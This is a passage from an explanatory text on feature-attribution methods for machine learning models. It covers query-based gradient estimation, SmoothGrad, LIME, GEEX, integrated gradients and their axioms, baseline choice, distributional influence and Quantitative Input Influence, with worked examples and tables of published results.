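One-sided differences need n + 1 queries for n inputs, or 268,204 queries for a colour photograph of 299 × 299 pixels. They recover every weight of a linear model exactly, so a provider that withholds gradients but returns precise scores increases the number of queries needed to copy such a model but does not prevent copying.

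### Averaging over random noise

Another approach is to change all the inputs at once, at random, and work out afterwards which changes went with higher scores. Let ε be a list of independent random numbers, one for each input, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed score is the average output over noisy copies of x:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)].

Its gradient can be computed from outputs alone. If z = x + ε is the point we query and q is the density of the noise, the average is the integral

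f_σ(x) = ∫ f(z) q(z − x) dz.

The input x now appears only inside q, so we differentiate q and leave f alone. For a bell curve, the derivative of q(z − x) with respect to xᵢ is q(z − x) × (zᵢ − xᵢ) / σ². Since zᵢ − xᵢ is the noise εᵢ,

∂f_σ/∂xᵢ = E[f(x + ε) × εᵢ] / σ².

To estimate the slope for income, we multiply each output by the noise added to income in that query, average the products and divide by the noise variance σ². The slope is positive if higher outputs tend to occur with higher incomes. The formula also works for trees and yes-or-no decisions. For a loan refusal, the smoothed score is the chance that the model would refuse a noisy copy of the applicant. This chance can have a slope even where a small change in income would not change the decision.

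In the two-input example, the average of (b + noise)² is b² + σ², so the smoothed score is a(b² + σ²). With σ = 0.5, its gradient at a = b = 1 is (1.25, 2), compared with the exact gradient of (1, 2). More queries won't remove the difference, because the estimate converges to the gradient of the smoothed score. The noise can also push a and b outside the range from 0 to 1. The formula still applies there, but a trained model may behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data.

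Smoothing can also attribute influence to the wrong input. At a = 1, b = 0, the smoothed gradient is (0.25, 0), which attributes influence only to a. But changing a alone from this point does not affect the original score, while increasing b raises it.

The raw formula needs many queries because it multiplies the noise by the whole output. If the score is 0.9 everywhere, every true slope is zero, but with σ = 0.1 a single query estimates each slope with a standard deviation of 9. Averaging 100 queries only reduces that to 0.9. Subtracting f(x) from each output does not change the expected value, because the noise averages to zero, and in this example it removes the error completely. Querying in pairs, at x + ε and x − ε, has a similar effect.

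### SmoothGrad and LIME

Someone who has the gradients can average those instead. Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad in 2017 to reduce the speckle in saliency maps. It averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input. Baehrens and colleagues had already proposed a similar average over a box around the input. In a comparison in *Playing the network backward* (2026), SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies did better than the plain gradient on all six measures with scores for both.

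LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, needs only outputs. It generates altered copies of the input, queries the model on each, and fits a simple model g to the results, usually a linear one. The fit minimises the average of

π(x, a) × [f(a) − g(a)]²

over the altered copies a, plus a penalty for complexity. The weight π makes copies close to x count for more, and the penalty favours explanations with few inputs. The coefficients of g are the attributions. For photographs, LIME first groups similar neighbouring pixels and switches whole groups on or off, which saves queries but can only give one number per group.

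Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad and a simplified LIME converge to the same explanation. Their version uses Gaussian noise around x and an ordinary linear fit, without distance weights or a penalty. When the noise is independent across inputs, the slope of a linear fit for input i is the covariance between the output and that input, divided by the input's variance:

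cov(f(x + ε), εᵢ) / σ².

This equals the output formula for the gradient of the smoothed score, because the noise has mean zero. If the score has no jumps, that gradient is also the average of the gradients at the noisy inputs, which SmoothGrad computes. Both methods therefore approach (1.25, 2) in the two-input example with σ = 0.5.

The paper states the theorem for any function, but the equality fails when the function has jumps. For a tree or a thresholded decision, the slopes are zero almost everywhere, so SmoothGrad averages them and returns zero, while the linear fit still reflects the jumps.

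In tests on small neural networks for simulated data, company bankruptcies and online purchases, SmoothGrad and the simplified LIME agreed closely after about 100 noisy copies, far fewer than the theory required. However, these models had between 2 and 15 inputs, so finite differences would have needed at most 16 queries. In the paper's theoretical bounds, the number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs for SmoothGrad, and with that logarithm times the number of inputs for the linear fit. The extra sampling needed without gradients therefore increases with the number of inputs.

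The noise in the main experiments had a standard deviation σ of 1, equal to that of each standardised input in the bankruptcy and shopping data. An explanation at this width covers much of the population as well as the case being explained. Wider noise makes explanations more stable. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the bound on how fast explanations change between neighbouring inputs falls in proportion to 1/σ. The explanations are more stable because they describe a smoother function, so their stability is not evidence that they match the original model.

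*SMA* (2025) fits a linear regression to a closed language model's outputs on randomly altered versions of a text, which gives each token (a word or part of a word) a coefficient. Words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so these coefficients measure influence rather than slopes. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* also fits a substitute model to the black box, but scores whole sentences.

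### GEEX

Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, tested how well noisy queries can replace gradients for images. Their method, GEEX, estimates gradients at points between a baseline and the input, combines them, and multiplies the result by the difference between the input and the baseline. It therefore reports contributions, as integrated gradients do. They also tested the estimated gradient by itself. Each method that relied on outputs had 5,000 queries per explanation.

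They scored each explanation by deleting pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and measuring the average fall in the model's confidence as a share of its original value. These are the scores when deletion meant replacing a pixel with its baseline value:

| Method | Uses | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | ImageNet (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | 0.884 | 0.840 | 0.378 |
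| Estimated gradient | Outputs | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.381 |
| LIME | Outputs | 0.865 | 0.817 | 0.693 |
| RISE | Outputs | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.766 |
| GEEX | Outputs | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.795 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
| Random order | Nothing | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.400 |

RISE hides random regions of a picture and credits the pixels that remain visible when the score is high.

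The estimated gradient scores almost the same as SmoothGrad in all three columns, so seeing only the model's outputs made little difference here. But on photographs, both did worse than deleting pixels at random. Cai and Wunder attribute this to flat regions of the score, where slopes are close to zero even for pixels that matter. When they replaced deleted pixels with random values, SmoothGrad rose to 0.856 on photographs, above the random order's 0.743, but the estimated gradient reached only 0.729. The ranking of methods therefore depends partly on how the test deletes a pixel.

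Whether the query budget is large also depends on the size of the image. The digits and clothing images have 784 pixels, so 5,000 queries are more than six times what finite differences would need for one gradient. For the photographs, 5,000 queries are less than 2% of what finite differences would need. GEEX scored worse than integrated gradients on the photographs, but the gap narrowed as the query budget increased.

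To get more useful estimates from 5,000 queries on photographs, Cai and Wunder blurred the noise so that neighbouring pixels changed together. Each query is then more likely to disrupt a whole local pattern, such as an edge. But the gradient formula assumes independent noise for each pixel, so with blurred noise it returns a blurred gradient. They accept this loss of correctness in exchange for usefulness, and recommend blurring the noise only for inputs with many dimensions.

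## Adding up gradients along a path from a baseline

GEEX reports contributions, so its numbers should add up to the difference between the model's scores for the input and the baseline. The slopes at a single point don't generally add up to this difference, even if you multiply each slope by the value of its feature.

### Why a slope is not a share

In a linear model such as the investment example, each input's contribution is its coefficient times its value. Gradient times input applies the same idea to a deep network, using slopes in place of coefficients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls this product a reasonable starting point.

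In the two-input example f(a, b) = a × b², the gradient at a = b = 1 is (1, 2). Both inputs equal 1, so multiplying each input by its gradient also gives 1 and 2. These products add up to 3, although the score is 1. The sum is too large because the score is a product of three factors, a, b and b. Each factor's slope measures its effect while the other two are already at full value, so adding the three effects counts the same score three times.

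Where a score has levelled off, as in the earlier example of a function that is flat once x exceeds 1, the error is in the opposite direction and x receives zero attribution.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' method, integrated gradients, collects the slopes on the way to the input instead of only at the end. It starts at a baseline x′ and moves to x in a straight line, changing every input at a steady rate. The contribution of input i is its total change multiplied by its average slope along the way:

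IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt,

where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(t) = f(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the score at position t on the line. By the chain rule,

g′(t) = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)).

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the contributions on the right.

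In the two-input example with baseline (0, 0), the points on the line are (t, t), where the slopes are t² for a and 2t² for b. These slopes average 1/3 and 2/3 along the line. Both inputs change by 1, so their contributions are 1/3 and 2/3, which add up to the score of 1. In the levelled-off example, suppose the score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and the input is x = 2. On the path from a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying this by the change in x, which is 2, gives x the full contribution of 1.

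The proof requires the slopes to exist along almost all of the line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a case where they don't. The score is the larger of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0), and the input is (1, 1). Everywhere on the line between them x₁ = x₂, so neither slope exists. For inputs just off this line, the contributions exist but change abruptly from one side to the other, with the whole score going to x₁ at (1, 0.99) and to x₂ at (0.99, 1).

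Many neural networks contain such creases because they use units that replace negative values with zero. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) proved in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that integrated gradients can then be very sensitive to small changes in the input. They also proved a limit on this sensitivity for models whose gradient changes gradually.

### Computing the contributions

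A program replaces the integral with a sum:

1. Choose a baseline x′ and compute f(x) and f(x′).
2. Divide the line from x′ to x into m equal steps.
3. Compute the gradient at the end of each step, that is, at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m.
4. Average the m gradients and multiply each average slope by xᵢ − xᵢ′.
5. Add up the results and compare the total with f(x) − f(x′). If they differ too much, increase m and repeat.

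Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the approximation within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. In the two-input example, ten steps give (0.385, 0.77), a total of 1.155, and a hundred steps give a total of 1.015. These totals are too high because the slopes increase along the line and the program evaluates each slope at the far end of its step. Evaluating them at the midpoints gives a total of 0.9975 with ten steps.

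The check in step 5 can miss errors that cancel between inputs. It also can't detect a poor baseline, because completeness holds for every baseline.

The method helped reveal a design fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given biological target. Several atoms in one molecule received identical contributions although they had different neighbours. Inspecting the network showed that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so it treated atoms alike if they were of the same type and had the same number of each type of bond. In another network, which predicts what kind of answer a question calls for, the word "charles" counted towards predicting a yes-or-no answer. Both findings are useful leads, but the first is better established because it was traced to the network's design.

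### Axioms and cost sharing

Sundararajan and colleagues defended their method mainly with axioms, because they knew of no experiment that could separate the faults of an attribution method from those of the model or the test data. They appealed to six properties:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a nonzero contribution.
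- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their internal wiring differs.
- **Completeness.** The contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- **Dummy.** A feature that never affects the score gets zero.
- **Linearity.** If a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two features never changes the score, and they have equal values and equal baselines, they get equal contributions.

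Gradients fail the sensitivity axiom where the score has levelled off. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the score backwards through the network's layers, avoid this by using finite differences instead of gradients. But the chain rule does not generally hold for finite differences, so both methods can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function.

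Integrated gradients correspond to a cost-sharing rule that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974. The rule divides the cost of a shared facility among its users when that cost depends on all their demands. As the demands grow from zero to their final levels in fixed proportion, each user pays the marginal cost of every small increase in their own demand. For example, if two users have demands a and b and the cost is a × b², they pay 1/3 and 2/3 of the bill, respectively, at a = b = 1.

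A straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the input. For any path γ(t) between them, the contribution of input i is

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt,

and these contributions are also complete. The choice of path can reverse the ranking. In the two-input example, raising a first has no effect while b is zero, and raising b afterwards adds the whole score, so the contributions are (0, 1). Raising b first gives (1, 0). The average over the two orders is (1/2, 1/2), which is the Shapley value.

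### What the axioms single out

Two claims in the 2017 paper do not hold as stated: that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, dummy and linearity, and that the straight line is the only path that also preserves symmetry.

Lundstrom and colleagues traced the error in the claim about path methods to a theorem borrowed from cost sharing. In cost sharing, higher demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share, but a model's score can fall as an input rises, so attributions must sometimes be negative. Without the ban on negative shares, the axioms also allow paths that double back. In the two-input example, one such path goes once around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). It attributes −1 to a and 2 to b. The total is correct, but a's contribution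 is negative even though raising a never lowers the score.

To exclude such results, they added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no input may get a negative contribution if moving inputs from their baseline values towards their actual values never lowers the score. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over paths that never double back. These averages include integrated gradients but also the Shapley value.

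The symmetry claim fails because the axiom applies only when two interchangeable features have equal values and equal baselines. Lerma and Lucas showed in 2021 that a method can follow the straight line in those cases and another path in all others, and still satisfy the axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fix this by adding an axiom that changing a feature's units must not change its contribution. For example, a temperature must get the same contribution if both its input and baseline values are converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Integrated gradients satisfy this axiom, but slopes and gradient times input do not. Among methods that use a single path without doubling back, only integrated gradients satisfy both axioms.

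Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also give three characterisations that do not assume a path. One uses linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, the axiom about units and proportionality. Proportionality means that if the score depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each input's contribution is proportional to its value. This suits investors who put money into a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for machine learning.

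Another proof assumes symmetric monotonicity along with completeness, dummy and linearity. Under symmetric monotonicity, if one input's slope is never greater than another's anywhere between the baseline and the input being explained, its contribution per unit of change can't be greater either. The axiom also applies when the two inputs belong to different models. For networks with creases, the proof needs either non-decreasing positivity as an additional axiom or a version of symmetric monotonicity that doesn't use exact slopes.

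The last characterisation starts from products of powers, with each input measured from its baseline. Each input's share is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents, so a gets 1/3 of a × b² and b gets 2/3. A continuity condition then extends the rule to all functions that a power series can represent. For x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂, the rule gives x₁ a share of 100/101, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive given the function's structure, but it is reasonable for someone who wants to know what happens when an input is missing, because setting either input to zero removes the entire score.

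Integrated gradients and the Shapley value disagree more sharply in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues. The score is the smaller of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are 0 and 0 at the baseline and 1 and 3 in the case being explained. On the straight line between these points, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients give it the whole score of 1 and give x₂ nothing. The Shapley value gives each 1/2. If a lender scores applicants by the weaker of two ratings, integrated gradients correctly identify the rating that an applicant should improve, but they give nothing to the other rating, even though setting it to zero would reduce the score to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective which answer to prefer, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single attribution method is best.

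### Choosing a baseline

None of these axioms determines the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and whose score is near zero, so that the contributions add up to approximately the whole score. A low score is not enough, because an imperceptibly altered picture of a microscope can score zero for "elephant", and using it as the baseline may make the attributions reflect the alteration. For photographs they use a black image. For text they set the vectors that represent the words to zero, which works in practice although no real text has such vectors.

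A black baseline fails when black pixels are part of the evidence for a prediction. The formula multiplies each average slope by xᵢ − xᵢ′, which is zero for every black pixel. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a blackbird, where the bird's black pixels get no credit however much the model relies on them.

The choice of baseline can determine which pixel gets the credit, as a picture with two pixels shows. Let p be the brightness of a pixel on the bird and q that of a pixel in the sky, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and let the score be (1 − p) × q. The score is highest for a dark bird against a bright sky. For the picture p = 0, q = 1, it is 1. With a black baseline, only q changes along the line from the baseline to the picture, so the sky gets 1 and the bird gets 0. With a white baseline, only p changes, so the bird gets 1 and the sky gets 0. Both explanations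 are complete, because both baselines have a score of 0 and the credits add up to 1 in each case.

Such a zero can be correct. If the baseline applicant earns $40,000, another applicant with the same income rightly gets zero for income, because income explains none of the difference between their scores. The zero is misleading for the blackbird because the model uses black as evidence of the bird, even though the user takes black to mean "nothing there".

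### Averaged baselines

An obvious repair is to average the results for black and white, as a TensorFlow tutorial does. In the blackbird example, this gives each pixel 1/2. Erion and colleagues went further in 2021 with expected gradients, which use examples from the training data as baselines. If D is the distribution of baselines, then

EGᵢ(x) = E[IGᵢ(x, x′)], with x′ drawn from D.

Completeness now applies to the average score over baselines, so the contributions add up to f(x) − E[f(x′)]. Suppose that a and b in the two-input example are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average score is then 1/6, and the contributions at a = b = 1 are 11/36 for a and 19/36 for b. They add up to 5/6, the difference between the score of 1 and the average.

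Few pixels have the same value in every training image, so expected gradients largely remove the blind spot for any one colour. But the explanation depends on the choice of data set, and positive and negative contributions from different baselines can cancel. Averaging also takes more computation. With 100 baselines and 50 steps each, one explanation needs 5,000 gradients. A program can use fewer by drawing a new baseline and a random point on the line from it to the input for each gradient, but this adds sampling error.

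Erion and colleagues object to using all-black and all-white images as baselines because such images are unlike the model's training data. A real photograph avoids this problem at the baseline, but the images along the path are blends of two photographs, which are also unlike the training data.

### Other paths

Xu and colleagues (2020) changed the path instead, because they were concerned that a baseline introduces information of its own. Their path starts with a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. The bird's pixels darken as the blur disappears, so they can receive credit. However, the blurred copy still contains broad areas of colour, and the contributions do not account for any part of the score that these already produce.

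Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) blamed the speckle in attribution maps on noise that builds up along the straight line. Their guided path adapts to the model's gradients to avoid much of that noise. But when the path depends on the model, linearity is no longer guaranteed, because the path for a sum of two models may differ from the path for either one. Sarpong and Commey also list paths that a generative model defines.

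### Averaging slopes over a distribution

We can also average slopes without a path. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, define the distributional influence of input i as

χᵢ(f, P) = ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) P(x) dx,

the average slope of f over a distribution P of inputs. Here f is the quantity of interest, the property of the model's behaviour that the user wants to explain, such as the score for one class. P describes the cases to which the explanation applies.

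If P contains a single point, the average is the plain gradient there, which is (1, 2) in the two-input example. If P spreads evenly over the line from a baseline to the input, the average is the one used in integrated gradients, and multiplying it by x − x′ gives the contributions. At a = b = 1 with baseline (0, 0), this multiplication has no effect because both inputs change by 1. At a = 1, b = 0.5, b's average slope is four times a's (1/3 versus 1/12), but its contribution is only twice as large (1/6 versus 1/12).

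Averaging gradients over other distributions of inputs can answer broader questions. For example, averaging over all pictures of cats shows what typically moves the "cat" score. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* that averaging over a normal distribution centered on the input gives SmoothGrad.

Leino and colleagues also measure the influence of units inside a network. They split the network into a part h, which computes the units' values from the input, and a part g, which computes the score from those values. A unit's influence is the slope of g with respect to that unit, averaged over P. To test the measure, they kept only the most influential units in one layer of an image classifier and used the reduced network to recognise a single class. For chainsaws, the share of pictures recognised rose from 14% with the original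 network to 71%. Choosing units by how active they were gave only 21%. They searched for the numbers of units that gave the best results, which raised the results of both reduced networks, so the comparison between the two is more informative than the improvement on the original.

### Why this class and not that one

An explanation of the "sports car" score may point to the wheels, which don't distinguish a sports car from a convertible. Leino and colleagues therefore use a comparative quantity, the score for one class minus the score for another:

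f(x) = f_sports car(x) − f_convertible(x).

The slope of the difference between the "sports car" and "convertible" scores is the difference between their slopes. If brightening a wheel pixel raises both scores equally, the pixel's comparative influence is zero. If brightening a roof pixel raises the "sports car" score and lowers the "convertible" score, the sizes of the two effects add up.

The researchers ranked the units in a middle layer by their influence on this difference, then found the pixels that most affected the top units. For the "sports car" score alone, the two most influential units corresponded to a wheel and the side of the car. For the difference, the most influential unit corresponded to the hard top. The result makes sense, but it is based on a visual check of a few pictures.

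Comparing two class probabilities adds information only when there are more than two classes. If a lender's model outputs a default probability p and a repayment probability 1 − p, their difference is 2p − 1, so every slope of the difference is twice the corresponding slope of p.

Lu and colleagues applied the same idea to BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They subtracted the score for "are" from the score for "is" in sentences where another noun comes between the subject and the verb. They then averaged the slopes along a straight line, using the model's placeholder for a hidden word as the baseline. In the examples they show, the subject raises the correct verb's score relative to the other verb's, and the other noun lowers it.

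### Influence without completeness

Leino and colleagues derive distributional influence from three axioms:

- **Linear agreement.** In a linear model, an input's influence is its coefficient.
- **Distributional marginality.** If two models have the same slope for an input wherever P has any probability, the input has the same influence in both.
- **Distribution linearity.** The influence over a mixture of distributions is the weighted average of the influences over each.

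The proof starts with a P that contains only one point, where the slope for input i is s. The linear model s × xᵢ has the same slope there. By marginality, the input has the same influence in both models, and by linear agreement that influence is s. Every distribution is a mixture of single points, so by distribution linearity the input's influence under any P is its average slope over P.

Because of marginality, a model's behaviour on inputs outside P can't affect the result. When P consists of real photographs, integrated gradients from a black baseline don't have this property, because the path passes through darkened images that may not be in the training data. But averaging gradients over real photographs no longer explains the prediction for one particular picture, and the averages need not add up to any score.

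Leino and colleagues reject the demand that influence measures satisfy completeness. In their view, completeness is a property for measures that divide up an outcome, whereas influence is a measure of sensitivity. They add that even measures of voting power do not all satisfy completeness, citing Straffin's analysis of two such indices, one complete and one not. In that analysis, which index is appropriate depends on how statistically independent the voters are.

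## Measuring influence by replacing one input

Gradients aren't useful when the model makes a decision using a threshold, or when an input, such as gender, can't change by small amounts. In both cases, we can replace an input's value and record how the result changes.

### Counting pairs in a file of decisions

Sometimes the records already contain the replacement. If two applicants in a bank's file differ only in gender, and the bank accepted one and refused the other, gender made the difference between the two decisions. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, built a measure from such pairs. Let B be the set of profiles in the file, and let v(a) be 1 if the classifier accepted profile a and 0 if it refused it. The influence of input i is

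χᵢ = Σ |v(a′) − v(a)|,

summed over every profile a in B and every other profile a′ in B that differs from a only in input i. The calculation needs no access to the classifier. It gives one number per input for the whole file, so it doesn't explain any one person's outcome.

The measure follows from three axioms:

- Symmetry: renaming the inputs, or swapping the values of one input throughout, changes nothing.
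- Dummy: an input has zero influence if no two profiles that differ only in that input have different labels.
- Disjoint union: if we split the refused profiles into two groups and compare each with the same accepted profiles, the two influences add up to the influence for the whole file. The same holds when we split the accepted profiles.

We can see why these axioms lead to counting pairs by sorting the profiles into groups that agree on everything except input i. By disjoint union, we can compare accepted and refused profiles one pair of groups at a time. Comparisons between different groups contribute nothing, because profiles from different groups never differ only in input i. Within a group, symmetry makes the influence depend only on the number of accepted profiles, w, and the number of refused ones, l. Disjoint union then makes it proportional to w × l, the number of pairs with different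 decisions.

The Shapley value's usual axioms include additivity, which requires each input's influences to add up when we add the outputs of two classifiers. This axiom is too strong here. If one classifier accepts only young men and another accepts only young women, gender has the same influence in both by symmetry. Their sum accepts all young people, so gender has zero influence in it by the dummy axiom. By additivity, gender's two equal influences must then also be zero. Every classifier is a sum of classifiers that each accept a single profile, so the three axioms together would give every input zero influence in every classifier.

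For linear classifiers whose inputs range from 0 to 1, the measure ranks inputs by the absolute size of their weights. But increasing a weight can reduce its input's influence. Suppose a classifier has one input x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and accepts when wx is at least 0.5. The influence of x is 0.5 when w = 1 and 0.18 when w = 5. With the larger weight, the classifier accepts any x of at least 0.1, so two random values of x are less likely to get different decisions.

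The authors tested a version of the measure on Google's advertising. They simulated 1,200 browser users, spanning two genders, three age bands and two languages, and collected 32,451 ads. Language had an average influence of 0.033 on individual ads. Its highest influence, 0.167, was on a Spanish-language ad shown only to users who had chosen Spanish. They call the results illustrative, since Google was already known to show Spanish ads to Spanish speakers.

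The researchers could include every combination in that test because they chose the profiles, but ordinary data rarely contain every combination. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who earns less than $30,000, and its file records each applicant's exact age, income and debts. Income decides every case, but if no two applicants have the same age and debts, the measure gives income zero influence. The dummy axiom requires this result, because the file has no two applicants who differ only in income and received different decisions. Sliwinski and colleagues had this problem with pictures of faces. No two pictures differed in exactly one pixel, so the measure gave all 2,304 pixels zero influence.

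### Unary QII

Someone who can query the model can create the missing profiles. Anupam Datta and Yair Zick, two authors of the 2015 measure, did this with Shayak Sen in Quantitative Input Influence (QII), which they published in 2016. Its simplest form, unary QII, replaces one input at a time:

1. Choose a quantity of interest Q, such as the share of women whom the model approves.
2. Compute Q with everyone's real inputs.
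3. Give each person a new value of input i, drawn at random from the values in the whole data set, and keep the person's other inputs.
4. Run the model on the altered profiles and compute Q again.
5. Subtract the new value of Q from the old one.

In symbols,

ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ),

where X stands for the real inputs and X₋ᵢUᵢ for the same inputs with an independent draw Uᵢ in place of input i. Because the draw ignores the person's other inputs, it breaks any correlation between them and input i, at the price of some unrealistic combinations.

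Datta and colleagues explain the purpose with the example of a moving company that uses a model to hire staff. The inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, and men lift more on average. The model approves 20% of women. When an analyst replaces every woman's recorded gender with a random one, the number of women approved stays the same. When she replaces their lifting ability instead, the hiring of women rises by 20%, which we can read as going from 20% to 40%.

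These figures would arise if half the applicants were women, the model hired everyone above some lifting standard, and 20% of women and 60% of men met it. A woman with a randomly drawn lifting score would pass 40% of the time. The influence of lifting ability on women's approval is 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20, which is negative because women's real scores lower their approval rate. The influence of gender is zero. The distinction matters in American discrimination law, where an employer could defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

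### Outcomes for individuals and groups

The same procedure answers different questions depending on the quantity of interest. Let c(x) be 1 if the model approves a person with inputs x, and 0 if it refuses. For one person's outcome, the influence is

ι_ind(i) = c(x) − P(c(x₋ᵢUᵢ) = 1).

Suppose the model refuses a loan applicant but would approve her if her income were replaced with any of 30% of the incomes in the data. The influence of her income is 0 − 0.30 = −0.30, so her own income makes approval less likely than a random income from the data would.

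An alternative takes the outcome that the person actually received as the quantity of interest:

ι_act(i) = P(c(x₋ᵢUᵢ) ≠ c(x)).

This is the chance that input i is pivotal, meaning that randomly replacing it changes the decision. For the refused applicant it is 0.30. The two formulas agree for an approved person but differ in sign for a refused one. Neither gives the applicant's chance of approval if she tries to earn more, because the replacement incomes are drawn from everyone in the data, not from the incomes she could realistically reach.

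Averaging the pivotal chance over everyone gives a global measure of an input's importance. It resembles permutation importance, an older technique that shuffles an input's values among people and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. The average pivotal chance measures how often decisions change instead, so it can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. It can also detect influence that permutation importance misses. If shuffling an input makes 50 correct decisions wrong and 50 wrong decisions correct, accuracy stays the same although 100 decisions have changed.

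For a group Y, such as women, the influence on the approval rate is

ι_grp(i) = P(c(X) = 1 | X in Y) − P(c(X₋ᵢUᵢ) = 1 | X in Y).

The condition refers to people's real inputs, so a woman still counts as a woman even if the value drawn to replace her gender in the model's input is "male".

The last quantity is the gap between a group and everyone else:

Q_disp = |P(c = 1 | X in Y) − P(c = 1 | X not in Y)|.

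The influence of an input on the gap is the original gap minus the gap after randomising that input. At the moving company, the original gap is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. Randomising lifting ability gives men and women the same approval rate of 40%, which reduces the gap to zero. Lifting ability therefore has an influence of 0.40 on the gap, and gender again has no influence.

American employment practice usually compares selection rates by their ratio. Under the "80% rule", a protected group's rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. Datta and colleagues use the difference between the rates instead, because the ratio is unstable when approvals are rare. If a model approves one person in a thousand from one group and two in a thousand from another, a single extra approval in the first group can move the ratio from 0.5 to 1.

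Random draws also suit only some questions. To explain why the model refused one applicant and approved her neighbour, an analyst can use the neighbour as the baseline and replace the applicant's inputs with the neighbour's.

An exact calculation for one person requires running the model once for every value in the data set. A random sample takes much less computation. By a standard bound, about 740 draws put the estimate within 0.05 of the exact value at least 95% of the time, whatever the size of the data set.

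### Replacing a and b

Suppose a and b in the two-input example are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. At a = b = 1, the score a × b² is 1. Replacing a with a random value gives an average score of 1/2, so the influence of a is 1/2. Replacing b instead gives an average score of 1/3, so the influence of b is 2/3. The two influences add up to 7/6, although the score exceeds its overall average by only 5/6. Unary QII isn't designed to satisfy completeness, and the sum is too large here because each replacement reduces the same product.

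Now suppose the model approves every case with a score of at least 0.5. A random a reverses the approval if it is below 0.5, so a has an influence of 0.50 on the decision. A random b reverses it if its square is below 0.5, which happens when b is below 0.71, so b has an influence of 0.71. With a cutoff of 0.1, the influences fall to 0.10 and 0.32, because the case is further from the cutoff and fewer replacements reverse the decision.

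When a = b = 0, both inputs have zero influence on the score. Replacing either one leaves the other at zero, so the product stays zero. The score rises only when both are replaced together, and set QII, an extension of the method to several inputs, allows this.

### Influence compared with association

The simplest way to check a model for gender bias is to measure how closely its decisions follow gender. Datta and colleagues compared this approach with QII on two data sets, using models that were not in real use. The "adult" data, from the US census, describe people's age, education, occupation and family status, and the models predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The "arrests" data come from a long-running survey of young Americans, and the models predicted who had a history of arrests.

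They trained each type of model twice, once with gender as an input and once without. They then computed several measures of association, including correlation and mutual information (how much knowing a person's gender reduces uncertainty about the decision). For QII, they used the average pivotal chance.

| Model and data | Mutual information, with → without gender | Correlation, with → without gender | QII of gender, with → without gender |
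|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, adult | 0.045 → 0.043 | 0.218 → 0.215 | 0.036 → 0 |
| Support vector machine, adult | 0.046 → 0.044 | 0.220 → 0.218 | 0.044 → 0 |
| Decision tree, adult | 0.043 → 0.042 | 0.213 → 0.215 | 0.023 → 0 |
| Random forest, adult | 0.044 → 0.043 | 0.218 → 0.215 | 0.012 → 0 |
| Logistic regression, arrests | 0.049 → 0.050 | 0.265 → 0.253 | 0.135 → 0 |
| Support vector machine, arrests | 0.047 → 0.053 | 0.247 → 0.260 | 0.149 → 0 |
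| Decision tree, arrests | 0.054 → 0.051 | 0.262 → 0.257 | 0.116 → 0 |
| Random forest, arrests | 0.053 → 0.052 | 0.262 → 0.259 | 0.109 → 0 |

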